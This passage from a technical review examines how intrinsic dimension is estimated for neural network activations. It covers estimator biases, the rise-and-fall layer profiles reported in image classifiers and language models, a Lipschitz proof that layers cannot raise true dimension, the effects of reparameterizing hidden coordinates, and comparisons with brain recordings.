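Facco and colleagues' plot of the ratios helps to detect other problems. If the assumptions hold, the points lie along a straight line. Bends or scattered points at the end suggest edges, duplicates or a mixture of dimensions. The plot is a better test of the assumptions than the confidence interval, which only covers random error. For a 2-dimensional cloud, Doimo's estimate with k = 256 was 1.930 ± 0.001, so the actual error of 0.070 was far larger than the stated one.

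Artificial data can show how large the bias might be. The researcher generates clouds of points with a range of known dimensions, each with as many points as the real data, and applies the same estimator with the same settings. If the estimator returns 34 for both the real data and points sampled from a 50-dimensional cube, the true dimension could be 50. Testing several shapes, with and without edges and noise, is important because a correction based on one shape can make the estimate worse for another. The spread of the results is a better measure of uncertainty than any single correction.

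Researchers should fix an estimator's settings before seeing its estimate. Binnie and colleagues found that many estimators could match the true dimension of a test surface when given the best settings for that surface, but the same settings often failed on other surfaces. Real activations have no known true dimension to tune towards, so researchers can easily pick settings that give the result they expect.

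An estimator that relies on something other than distances is also worth trying. ESS uses the angles between neighbours, and it did well on the high-dimensional surfaces in Binnie and colleagues' tests. But in Doimo's comparison it took 80 minutes on 50,000 small images, while TwoNN, MLE and Gride took two minutes.

Finally, the researcher can give the network inputs made from a known number of variables, such as pictures of one object at different angles and under different lighting. A standard set of face images varies in two pose angles and one lighting angle, so its dimension is 3, and TwoNN gives 3.5 on the raw pixels. An ordinary network layer cannot raise the true dimension above that of its inputs, so repeating the measurement on a layer's activations for such images tests the estimator under realistic conditions.

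## Following the estimate from layer to layer

Repeating the estimate at every layer gives a layer profile, the curve of estimated dimension from the first layer to the last. In many image classifiers and language models, the curve rises and then falls. The network may be compressing its input by discarding details that don't matter for the output. It may be building new features, such as the grammatical role of a word, that give the activations more ways to vary. Or the curve may mostly reflect how many ways the task's inputs and correct outputs vary. The shape of the curve fits all of these explanations, so the most informative studies also change the inputs, the training or the network. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* disputes that the estimates follow the true dimension of the activations.

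### The rise and fall in image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of seven categories, such as koalas and butterflies, and applied TwoNN to each category separately. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated dimension, averaged over the categories, rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell to around ten at the output. The rise was smaller in AlexNet.

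The height of the peak is uncertain, because each estimate used only 450 images, and Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds. The estimates are still far smaller than the number of units. In a separate test with 1,440 pictures of 40 computer-generated objects, a layer of about 100,000 units had an estimated dimension of about 19.

Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer also tended to be more accurate. Ansuini and colleagues estimated this dimension from about 2,000 training images pooled across all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and their correlation with the error rate on new images was 0.94. The comparison covered only 14 networks from three families, so some other difference between the architectures could explain both the dimension and the error rate. When the researchers retrained one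 VGG network 50 times from different starting weights, the correlation disappeared (−0.003), probably because accuracy hardly varied between the runs. The dimension of the last hidden layer may therefore help to rank architectures, but there is no evidence that it helps to choose the best of several similar training runs.

The clouds of activations were strongly curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. As a control, Ansuini and colleagues generated random points with the same variances and correlations as the activations but no other structure. TwoNN gave a much higher dimension for these points, so the low value for the real activations must come from relationships that linear correlations don't capture.

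They also changed the training and the inputs to find out what produces the profile:

| Network | Change | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | Rises, then falls |
| VGG-16 | Random weights, no training | Low and nearly flat |
| Small network on MNIST | None | Falls throughout |
| Small network on MNIST | Random labels | Rises in the second half |
| Small network on MNIST | Random brightness added to each image | Rises, then falls |

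In the untrained network, the estimate stays about as low as it was for the pixels, because random layers roughly preserve the relative distances between images. Training raised the estimate in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer, so the architecture alone does not produce the profile.

In a control experiment, the network fitted random labels perfectly, but the estimate grew until it almost equalled the number of output units. Images of the same digit no longer shared a label, so the network could not treat them alike. The late fall therefore seems to depend on a regular relationship between images and labels, rather than on a general tendency of trained networks to compress. Random labels also raised d90 in the experiments of Li and colleagues, so they increased both kinds of intrinsic dimension.

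### Why the estimate rises first

An ordinary layer can't increase the true dimension, so the early rise in the estimate must have another cause, and the brightness experiment suggests one. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This gave the images one more way to vary, yet the estimate for the raw pixels fell from about 13 to about 3.

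This happened because the differences in brightness were far larger than the differences in shape. They stretched the cloud of images into something like a long, thin rod, so a point's nearest neighbours lay mostly along its length. The network still classified about 98% of the digits correctly, and the estimate now rose in the early layers. These layers presumably shrank the differences in brightness, so differences in shape affected the estimate again.

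*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes an extreme case in which multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the estimate to one, however many other coordinates there are. An early rise can therefore be a sign of compression, because the network is removing variation it does not need. The paper's experiments used artificial data with a known hierarchy of parts, and the estimate fell steadily from the first layer of a convolutional network to the last.

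The brightness experiment changed the inputs, so it is good evidence that a dominant, irrelevant feature can make the estimate rise. It does not show that such features are the main cause of the rise in networks trained on ImageNet. Equalizing the brightness and contrast of the photographs before measuring those networks would test this directly.

### A peak in the middle of language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension layer by layer in OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models, each with 32 layers of 4,096 units. (They are not the Cheng and colleagues who studied random subspaces.) They drew 50,000 passages of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections of text, recorded the vector at the last token of each passage, and applied Gride to groups of 10,000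 passages.

The estimates were in the tens, with a clear peak that began around layer 6 or 7 in most of the models and was mostly over by layer 20. OPT had a later peak, from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the final layers.

The true dimension can grow from layer to layer in a language model, unlike in an image classifier, because later layers add context to the vector at the last token. We should therefore expect some rise even if the model does nothing interesting with the text.

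As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each collection before cutting it into passages, which preserved the word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. The models had just as many earlier tokens to draw on, but the estimate stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the only model they followed through training, the peak also became higher and sharper over time. These results favour the explanation that the peak comes from building new features, since it depends both on learning and on text with a structure the model can use.

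To see what the layers represent, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers to answer questions about a sentence from the activations of a single layer. Accuracy on questions about surface properties, such as sentence length, fell around the peak. Accuracy on questions about grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, was at or near its highest within the peak. The same was true of classifiers that judged whether a film review was positive or a comment was toxic.

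Accuracy on these tasks mostly stayed high after the dimension fell, so a layer does not need a high dimension to hold this kind of information. That information seems to first become easy to extract at the peak.

Different models also represented passages similarly at their peaks. Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how close the two passages were in another. They were usually close when both layers came from the models' peaks, although this was also true of some other pairs of layers. But passages that were neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer of the same model, so the peak layers group passages differently from the first layer.

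Models with an earlier peak were better at predicting the next token. Over 15 combinations of model and text, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65. The combinations include only five models, so one unusual model, such as OPT, could strongly affect the result. The evidence that models with higher peaks predict better is weaker (the correlation with prediction error was −0.46, p = 0.09).

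Joshi and colleagues related the dimension profile to when a model's answer emerges. In multiple-choice tests, they converted each layer's activations directly into a next-token prediction. In most of the 28 models, confident answers first appeared close to the peak in the dimension of the output from each layer's last component. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the changes in dimension steeper. This link is mainly a correlation across layers. It fits an explanation based on task structure, since an answer with only a few possible values takes few dimensions to represent.

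### Sentences with a known number of choices

Nobody knows how many independent variables a model has to represent in natural text, so Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated sentences by filling slots for 12 kinds of word, such as jobs, colours and animals, with 50 possible words for each. In one dataset they chose every word independently, which gives 12 independent choices per sentence. In others they chose neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which leaves six, four or three independent choices. Each word was equally common in all the datasets.

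Intrinsic dimension was measured with TwoNN, and linear dimension with a threshold of 99% of the variance. In trained models, both were higher at every layer when the sentences involved more independent choices. Because the experiment changed the inputs directly, this is strong evidence that the structure of the text affects the profile.

Going from 3 choices to 12 raised the estimated intrinsic dimension by about 25 in several Pythia models, although only 9 choices were added. A choice among 50 words can add more than one dimension, because the words can differ from each other in many ways.

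Shuffling the words within each sentence reduced the intrinsic dimension to a narrow, low range and raised the linear dimension. Lee and colleagues also compared both dimensions with the size of each dataset after compression by gzip, a standard program that detects repeated strings but not meaning. The linear dimension closely followed the compressed size in seven of the nine models, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 1. The intrinsic dimension showed no significant correlation with compressed size.

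Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the form of the text and the intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. The comparison with gzip supports this less than it seems to. Among the coherent datasets, the compressed size and the intrinsic dimension both fall as the number of choices falls. The overall correlation vanishes because shuffling raises the compressed size but lowers the intrinsic dimension. The argument therefore depends mostly on the effect of shuffling. Shuffled sentences are very unlike the text the models learned from, so shuffling may lower the dimension for reasons other than the loss of meaning.

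The changes during training fit their interpretation better. Early in the Pythia models' training, the number of choices affected the intrinsic dimension of both shuffled and coherent text. After about 1,000 training steps, the effect became small for shuffled text but remained large for coherent text. At about the same time, the models started to improve on tests of language and reasoning. This is a correlation over time, but it suggests that the models had begun to represent more than the variety of words.

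Across the Pythia models, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the number of units per layer and reached the thousands, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens.

Reporting the intrinsic dimension as a share of the layer's width can be misleading. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found that it was only 1–3% of the width in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. But a dimension of 20 is 2.6% of a layer with 768 units and 1% of one with 2,048, even though the activations vary in just as many ways.

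### Which constructions raise the curve

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, made smaller changes to the text. They compared simple and complex versions of sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, again at the last token. For reference, they located each model's peak on ordinary text.

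| Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex version had a higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "The tutor is writing and the banker is listening" | "The tutor is writing that the banker is listening" | From around the start of the peak onwards |
| "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" | "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" | Before the peak; afterwards the gap closed or reversed |
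| "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" | "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold" | At most layers, by a small margin |

The first row is shortened from sentences with four clauses. Replacing "and" with "that" nests each clause inside the one before it. In the second row, the complex version separates the subject, "potters", from its verb, which makes the sentence harder for people to process. In the third, either the friend or the mother could have given birth.

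The comparison controls for most of the words, so the differences must come largely from how the models handle the constructions. These differences support the idea that the models build extra features for nested clauses in their middle layers. The evidence is less clear for the other two contrasts, where the gaps were smaller or did not last.

Baroni and colleagues then tested how much each layer mattered by removing layers one at a time and counting how often the model's next token stayed the same. Removing a layer generally changed more predictions for nested clauses than for clauses joined by "and". In four of the six models, the damage was especially large around the peak. Qwen was most sensitive just after its peak, and in Gemma the drop late in the peak was larger for the simpler sentences. The other two contrasts showed no such differences.

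This intervention removes everything a layer does, not just the dimensions it adds. It supports the claim that the layers around the peak matter for nested clauses in most of the models. Testing whether the high dimension itself matters would require lowering it without changing the rest of the computation.

### The last word matters

The final words of the samples can also distort a comparison between two kinds of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that passages ending in nouns had a higher estimated dimension than passages ending in prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the passages ending in prepositions had the higher estimate.

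To explain this, Osman and colleagues kept the sample at 10,000 passages and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. Passages that end in the same noun tend to cluster. Suppose Gride compares the distances to a passage's 64th and 128th neighbours. With 400 passages per noun, both neighbours usually end in the same noun as the passage, so the estimate describes how context changes the representation of one word. They call this the local regime. With only ten passages per noun, both neighbours must end in other nouns, so the estimate describes how different words are arranged, which they call the global regime.

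The change should begin when the number of passages per noun equals the rank of the farther neighbour. In this example, that means 128 passages per noun, or about 78 nouns. All eight models tested changed at the predicted point. Using more nouns lowered the estimate in the local regime and raised it in the global regime, up to a ceiling.

The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so these clusters of words are probably not its cause. But a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers when the sample was close to the point where the regime changes. Osman and colleagues attribute it to the clusters loosening in those layers, which moves the estimate from one regime to the other partway through the network. Some of the late peaks in ordinary text might have the same cause, since in a sample of natural passages some final words occur hundreds of times and others only once.

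Their result also raises a problem for one of the experiments with shuffled text. Lee and colleagues' coherent sentences all end in the name of one of 50 jobs, so a sample of 10,000 has about 200 sentences per job. After shuffling, the sentences can end in any of several hundred words. Spreading the sample over more final words lowers the estimate in the local regime, which could explain part of the drop that Lee and colleagues attribute to the loss of meaning. Shuffling every word except the last would test this explanation.

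Cheng and colleagues' shuffling experiment largely avoids this problem. They cut both the original and the shuffled text at arbitrary points, so the last tokens should be about equally varied in both. Their result is therefore better evidence that the peak depends on the structure of the text.

### Comparisons with brains

*Prune and distill* (2022) applied the nearest-neighbour method to recordings from four areas of the rat visual cortex. The researchers showed anaesthetized rats ten objects in 38 views each and recorded 131 to 260 units per area. Each of the 380 views gave one point per area, whose coordinates were the units' average responses. The researchers report that the rat visual cortex and deep networks reformat image information in similar ways.

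This fits the compression explanation, since Ansuini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the rat's later visual areas discard features such as brightness. But the correlation has only four points along the pathway. Neurons' responses also vary from one presentation to the next, and averaging may leave some noise that affects the estimates.

The comparisons with human brains use language. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and electrical recordings from nine others who heard a single podcast. For six language models and three speech models, it fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from one layer's activations, then tested the formula on new recordings.

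The layer that best predicted brain activity was usually at the peak in dimension or next to it. In seven of the nine models, the estimated dimension and the accuracy of predicting brain scans had a rank correlation above 0.8 across layers. In the language models, next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer, while the prediction of brain activity was best 40–70% of the way through, so skill at next-word prediction does not seem to explain why those layers predict brain activity best.

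High dimension and accurate brain predictions coincided less closely for photographs. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, put captions of 906 photographs through language models and used the activations to predict the brain activity of eight people who had seen the photographs without captions. In the two best models, predictions were most accurate just after the last layers of high dimension. But the activations best matched the pattern of similarities in brain areas that respond to places much later, near the end of the network, so high dimension is a poor guide to the best layer for those areas.

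Both studies suggest that the layers around the peak build features that are also useful for describing brain activity. To go beyond correlations, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* fine-tuned one layer of a speech model to predict brain scans. The layer's estimated dimension rose, and the meaning of the speech became easier to extract from the layer's activations. This shows that training for a closer match to the brain can raise the dimension, at least in one model, but not that raising the dimension would improve the match.

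The same study tested that possibility with artificial features. It gave each word a random vector and passed it through random wave-like functions to produce high-dimensional representations without any knowledge of language. These representations had an estimated dimension above 150, but their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.04 with the brain scans. The best layers of the language and speech models had lower dimensions but reached correlations above 0.1.

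## Checking whether the layer estimates are dimensions

In image classifiers, the estimated dimension rises through the early layers, although an ordinary layer cannot raise the true dimension. Rickmer Schulte and David Rügamer examine this contradiction in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* and conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even well enough to tell which of two layers has the higher one. Their proof is short and, for convolutional networks, hard to dispute. How much this result matters depends on whether researchers need the estimates to be true dimensions.

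### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

A function f is Lipschitz if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Linear layers, convolutions, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalization steps are all Lipschitz. A composition of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so a whole network built from these parts is too.

Nearest-neighbour estimators aim at what mathematicians call the pointwise dimension. Let μ(r) be the share of the data within distance r of a point. On a d-dimensional surface, μ(r) shrinks in proportion to rᵈ, so d is the limit of log μ(r) / log r as r goes to zero. The proof compares this limit before and after a layer:

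1. Take all the inputs within a small distance ρ of a point x.
2. The layer puts all of them within Lρ of f(x).
3. The ball of radius Lρ around f(x) therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius ρ around x.
4. It follows that the dimension at f(x) is at most the limit of log μ(ρ) / (log ρ + log L), where μ(ρ) is the share around x. As ρ shrinks, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays the same, so L drops out. What remains is the dimension at x.

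The same is true of the Hausdorff dimension, which depends on how fast the number of sets needed to cover a cloud of points grows as the sets shrink. If sets of width w cover the inputs, the layer turns them into sets of width at most Lw that cover the outputs.

The estimate rises in layers where the true dimension cannot, so the size of its error must change from layer to layer. Researchers often defend high estimates as lower bounds that still allow comparisons between layers, but those comparisons depend on the estimate rising and falling with the true dimension. The later fall in the estimate is compatible with the theorem, though a changing error could also produce some of it.

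A few operations are not Lipschitz because their output can jump, such as rounding or sending an input to whichever parts of the network score highest. These jumps are unlikely to reconcile the estimates with the theorem. If a network chooses among finitely many routes, we can group the inputs by route and apply the theorem to each group. The Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is the largest of the groups' dimensions. Standard self-attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens, has no single Lipschitz constant L for all possible inputs, but it has one for inputs of limited size.

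Schulte and Rügamer's proof also covers data that lie on several separate surfaces, such as one for each class of images. Pointwise dimension is local, so the proof applies to each surface. A changing mixture of dimensions does not explain the rise either, because the estimates for single ImageNet classes also rose in the networks they tested.

### One token and finite text

The last-token estimates for Llama, Mistral and Pythia also rise in the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer count this as the same contradiction. However, the theorem compares a layer's whole input with its whole output, and the last token's new vector depends on the vectors of earlier tokens as well as its own.

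Suppose a prompt has two tokens. The first token's vector varies with a number *a*, and the second's varies with an independent number *b*. The cloud of last-token vectors then has dimension 1. If the next layer copies *a* into the last token's vector, the cloud has dimension 2. The two vectors together have dimension 2 before and after the copy, as the theorem requires. The last-token cloud can therefore gain dimensions until it has as many as the whole prompt.

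Vision transformers are an even clearer case. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension at a special token that starts as the same vector for every image. Identical vectors form a single point, which has dimension 0, so at least part of the later rise in dimension is real.

They also argue, without using the Lipschitz property, that every layer of every language model has Hausdorff and pointwise dimension zero. A model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts could be written in one numbered list. Each layer turns this list into a list of vectors, and a set of points that can be listed has Hausdorff dimension zero. The pointwise dimension is also zero because, if a vector occurs with probability c, a ball of radius r around it has probability at least c however small r is, and log c / log r goes to zero as r shrinks.

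Digital images are also finite in number, since 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels allow only 256⁷⁸⁴ pictures. Schulte and Rügamer answer that an image approximates a continuous scene, so it makes sense to imagine images between two others, whereas nothing lies halfway between two tokens. This is a good reason to treat images as continuous, but the strict definition is still not useful for text. Under that definition, the sentences that Lee and colleagues generated have dimension zero whether they involve 3 independent choices or 12, yet the estimates for these datasets clearly differ.

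The fact that prompts are discrete also matters only at distances much smaller than those between the points in any sample. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens, and a typical study uses 10,000. The zero-dimension result is correct, but it has very little bearing on what an estimator finds in such a sample.

### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what drives the estimates. In the three language models, the average distance from a vector to its neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, it grew by similar amounts for close neighbours and for those as far away as the 64th nearest. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

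The changing distance ratios describe the rise in the estimate more than they explain it, because the estimate is calculated from them. The proposed reason for the growing distances, that the activation vectors get longer, is not enough to explain the rise, even though the curves for length and distance match closely. Lengthening every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, so the estimate changes only if the cloud of activations expands unevenly. Growing length is also not the general cause, because the vectors in the convolutional networks tended to get shorter through the layers while the estimates still rose at first.

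The closest match they found was with the entropy of the variance. To calculate it, subtract the average vector, find the variance along each principal component, and divide by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is zero if all the variance lies in one direction, and log n if n directions share it equally. The entropy curve had much the same shape as the dimension profile in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that both reflect how variance is spread over straight directions, with the spread widening in the early layers and narrowing later.

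The spread of variance probably influences the estimates but does not determine them. Ansuini and colleagues matched random points to the last hidden layer of VGG-16. These points have the same entropy as the real activations but a far higher TwoNN estimate. That estimate also kept growing as the researchers added points, while the estimate for the real activations stayed stable.

They also counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance at each layer of VGG-16. This count followed a similar curve in trained and untrained networks, but the TwoNN profile was nearly flat in the untrained ones. If the TwoNN profile were only another measure of linear spread, training should have changed both curves or neither. The 90% count is a cruder measure than entropy, so this comparison would be worth repeating with entropy.

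### Dimension at the scale of the sample

The factor L drops out of the proof only because the distances shrink to zero. An estimator uses the distances between neighbouring points in a finite sample, where stretching still affects the estimate.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* had already pointed out that a rise in dimension is impossible for smooth surfaces, and explained the rise in the estimates with a stretched coordinate. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 100,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbours are typically tens of units apart, so the width hardly affects the distances and the estimate is close to 1. A layer that divides the length by 100,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 throughout. With ten million points, there would be about 100 in each unit of length, close enough together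 for the width to affect the distances, and the estimate for the original strip would also be close to 2.

The strip also shows why entropy and estimated dimension can rise together. Almost all of its variance lies along its length, so its entropy is close to zero. The square has equal variance in two directions, so its entropy is log 2.

More data would remove the contradiction in this example, but the distance between neighbours shrinks too slowly in a cloud with many dimensions for that to be practical.

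One response is to treat the estimates as effective dimensions at a given scale, meaning roughly the number of directions in which the cloud of points extends well beyond the typical distance between neighbours. Similarly, Ansuini and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the number of coordinates needed to describe the points "without significant information loss", and note that for real data it always depends on the scale.

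With this definition, a rise no longer contradicts the theorem. It means a layer has made some small variations larger relative to the dominant ones, as in the experiment with random brightness. Many findings about language models also still hold. When shuffling the text or adding independent choices changes the estimate, the change still shows that the structure of the text affects the geometry of the activations.

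A layer with a low effective dimension can still take many variables to describe. In the brightness experiment, the network recognized digits by differences in shape that hardly affected the estimate for the raw images. If each layer receives only the output of the one before, any information in a late layer must also be present in the earlier ones, however low their estimates are.

Comparisons between layers also become harder to interpret. Each layer changes the spacing of the points, so using the same inputs and number of neighbours at every layer does not keep the scale constant. When the estimate falls, the network may have discarded some information or only scaled it down. Training a classifier to recover the information from each layer can help distinguish these cases. In the language models that the other Cheng and colleagues studied, information about grammar and meaning mostly remained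 easy to extract after the peak, so the fall does not show that the models had discarded it.

A plateau does not establish a single dimension either. The strip has one plateau near 1, at distances much larger than its width, and another near 2, at much smaller distances, and each is correct at its own scale.

Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that their values never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They acknowledge that passing this test is not enough. An estimator that returned 7 for every layer would pass it. The test would also reject an estimator for detecting a real rise in effective dimension.

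### Correcting for the known bias

The usual estimators greatly underestimate high intrinsic dimensions, so this bias could explain part of the layer profile. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) tried to correct for it in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. They distinguish the estimate from the true dimension, and use layer profiles to study both geometry and how the estimators behave.

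Their method simulates points in balls of every dimension up to 400 and finds the ball that best matches the real data. It compares the distances between neighbours and the angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours. In four pretrained convolutional networks, one version of the method gave layer estimates that rose and fell similarly to those from TwoNN and MLE, so underestimation in high dimensions is unlikely to be the only cause of the rise and fall.

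The height of the peak was much less certain. One version of the method matches both the average angle and how tightly the angles cluster around it, while another matches only the clustering. At the peak, the first gave values 100 to 214 dimensions lower than the second.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues with artificial data suggests a reason. They generated a 70-dimensional cloud and multiplied its points by different amounts, so that some lay much further from the centre than others. Using a simpler distance measure, they got an estimate of 22.8 when they matched both properties of the angles and 66.7 when they matched only the clustering. Dividing each point by its known multiplier raised the first estimate to 71.9. Activation vectors also vary in length from one input to another, and this variation alone may make an estimate far too low.

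### Rotating the hidden coordinates

The coordinates of a layer are partly arbitrary. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation vector h by a weight matrix W. If we replace h with Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WD⁻¹, the product is still Wh. The network computes the same function, so a measure that changes under this replacement cannot be a property of the function alone.

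Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied this test to parallel analysis, a way of counting principal components. The version he tested shuffles each unit's values separately across the data points, which destroys the relationships between units. It then keeps the leading components whose variance is clearly larger than in the shuffled data.

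The number of components the method finds can depend on the direction of the axes, even when the shape of the data stays the same. If the points lie along a line and only one unit varies, shuffling that unit's values leaves the variance unchanged, so the method finds no components. Rotating the line so that three units vary, with 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 of the variance, changes the result, because shuffling now breaks the correlation between the units and splits the variance over three directions. With at least 40 points and the usual 95% cutoff, the direction of the unshuffled line stands out and the method finds one component.

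Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of small language models and adjusted their weights to compensate. In a control experiment with four models, he subtracted the average vector from the activations for each text and made no other adjustment. The variances along the principal components stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the number of selected components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

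Most of the changes were probably small. In the main experiments, which also put all units on the same scale, the median change was 2 components, from original counts typically around 39. Even so, in the median comparison, the changes altered 26% of the decisions made by a scoring method that uses the components to judge whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer. Repeating the shuffles with a different random seed changed none of the 1,200 decisions that Karasan checked.

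These results do not apply to the layer profiles. A rotation preserves every distance between points, so the TwoNN, MLE and Gride estimates do not change. It also preserves the variances along the principal components, so the participation ratio and the entropy stay the same. Parallel analysis, however, is sensitive to rotation because it shuffles each unit separately.

### Stretching the hidden coordinates

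Uneven stretching can change nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension. Suppose a layer's activations fill a square. If we multiply one coordinate by 100,000 and divide the weights applied to it by 100,000, the network computes the same function, but the activations now fill a long strip. With 1,000 points, the estimate falls from about 2 to about 1. The true dimension stays at 2, because neither stretching the square nor undoing the stretch can raise the dimension.

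With ReLU units, ordinary weights can produce this effect, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number stretches its axis. Copying a unit also stretches its axis. Squared distances add up over units, so 100 copies multiply the unit's contribution by 100 and stretch the axis tenfold. Copying the dominant signal therefore lowers the estimate, while copying a weak one can raise it. Theiss and colleagues showed that function-preserving changes can alter activations in three ways, including duplication.

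Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested whether such changes also alter which points are neighbours. He inserted invertible matrices between the last hidden layer and the classifier in two small networks, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10. Every prediction stayed the same. For each point, he listed the ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, then divided the number of points in both lists by the number in either. This ratio averaged 0.72 in both networks.

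The share of neighbours that change is closer to 16% than the roughly 28% Cain describes, because two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 by this measure share about 8.4 members. Cain defined neighbours by the angle between vectors instead of the distance, and did not estimate dimension. His result confirms that neighbourhoods depend on the coordinates, but it does not show how much a TwoNN estimate would change.

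Networks trained separately have similar profiles, which suggests that training tends to produce similar scales for their units. Comparing networks with different normalization or weight decay is riskier, because their estimates could differ because of how their units are scaled, even if the networks process the inputs in much the same way.

A possible remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that the variance is equal in every direction. If two versions of a layer differ only by an invertible matrix, whitening makes them identical apart from a rotation, which doesn't affect TwoNN. Whitening would also test the entropy explanation, because it makes the entropy equal among layers of the same width. If the estimates still rose and fell across those layers, the spread of variance could not be the cause.

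However, whitening also magnifies directions in which the data hardly vary, including those that contain only noise, and it needs many more points than units. With no more points than units, it generally puts every pair of points at the same distance, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is infinite. Whitening therefore can't be used for convolutional layers with hundreds of thousands of units and 500 images per class. The language model studies come closer to having enough points, but 10,000 passages for 4,096 units is only about two and a half points per unit.

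## What would show simple organization

Even an accurate low estimate of dimension does not identify the variables or rules needed to support a claim of simple organization. Several other explanations can account for a low estimate. They are easier to test, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Any dataset in one number

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, retell John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) describes an equation by Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester that needs only one. Adjusting that parameter very precisely makes the equation fit any set of points, including an outline of an elephant. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, also uses a single parameter to fit drawings,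 small colour images and a voice recording.

The trick is to hide the data in the digits. Suppose the data are 0.31, 0.07 and 0.92. Writing the digits one after another gives the parameter α = 0.310792, and its first two digits are the first value. Multiplying α by 100 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.0792, which starts with the digits of the second value. Doing this again leaves 0.92. Boué works in binary, where doubling a number shifts its digits by one place, and then finds a smooth formula that has the same effect:

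f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a value in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), and τ is the number of binary digits kept for each value. α is the only number fitted to the data.

This model has one parameter, but it isn't simple. To store 1,000 values at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits, which is as much information as the list contains. Boué also shows that the formula can't predict how a series continues, because it only stores the values.

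The same trick could store 50,000 random labels for the MNIST images in one number with 50,000 decimal digits, although random subspace training needed 190,000 dimensions to memorize them. So the number of parameters means little unless we also know their precision and the procedure that turns them into outputs.

Counting bits allows a fairer comparison. At 32 bits each, the 750 numbers that describe the digit classifier hold 24,000 bits. Information theory shows that getting 90% of 50,000 random labels right takes at least 127,000 bits with any decoder. The 750 numbers therefore hold far too little information to store the labels one by one, so the true labels must follow regularities that the network can use. The network's accuracy on new images supports the same conclusion, but the bit count can be used even when there are no new examples to test.

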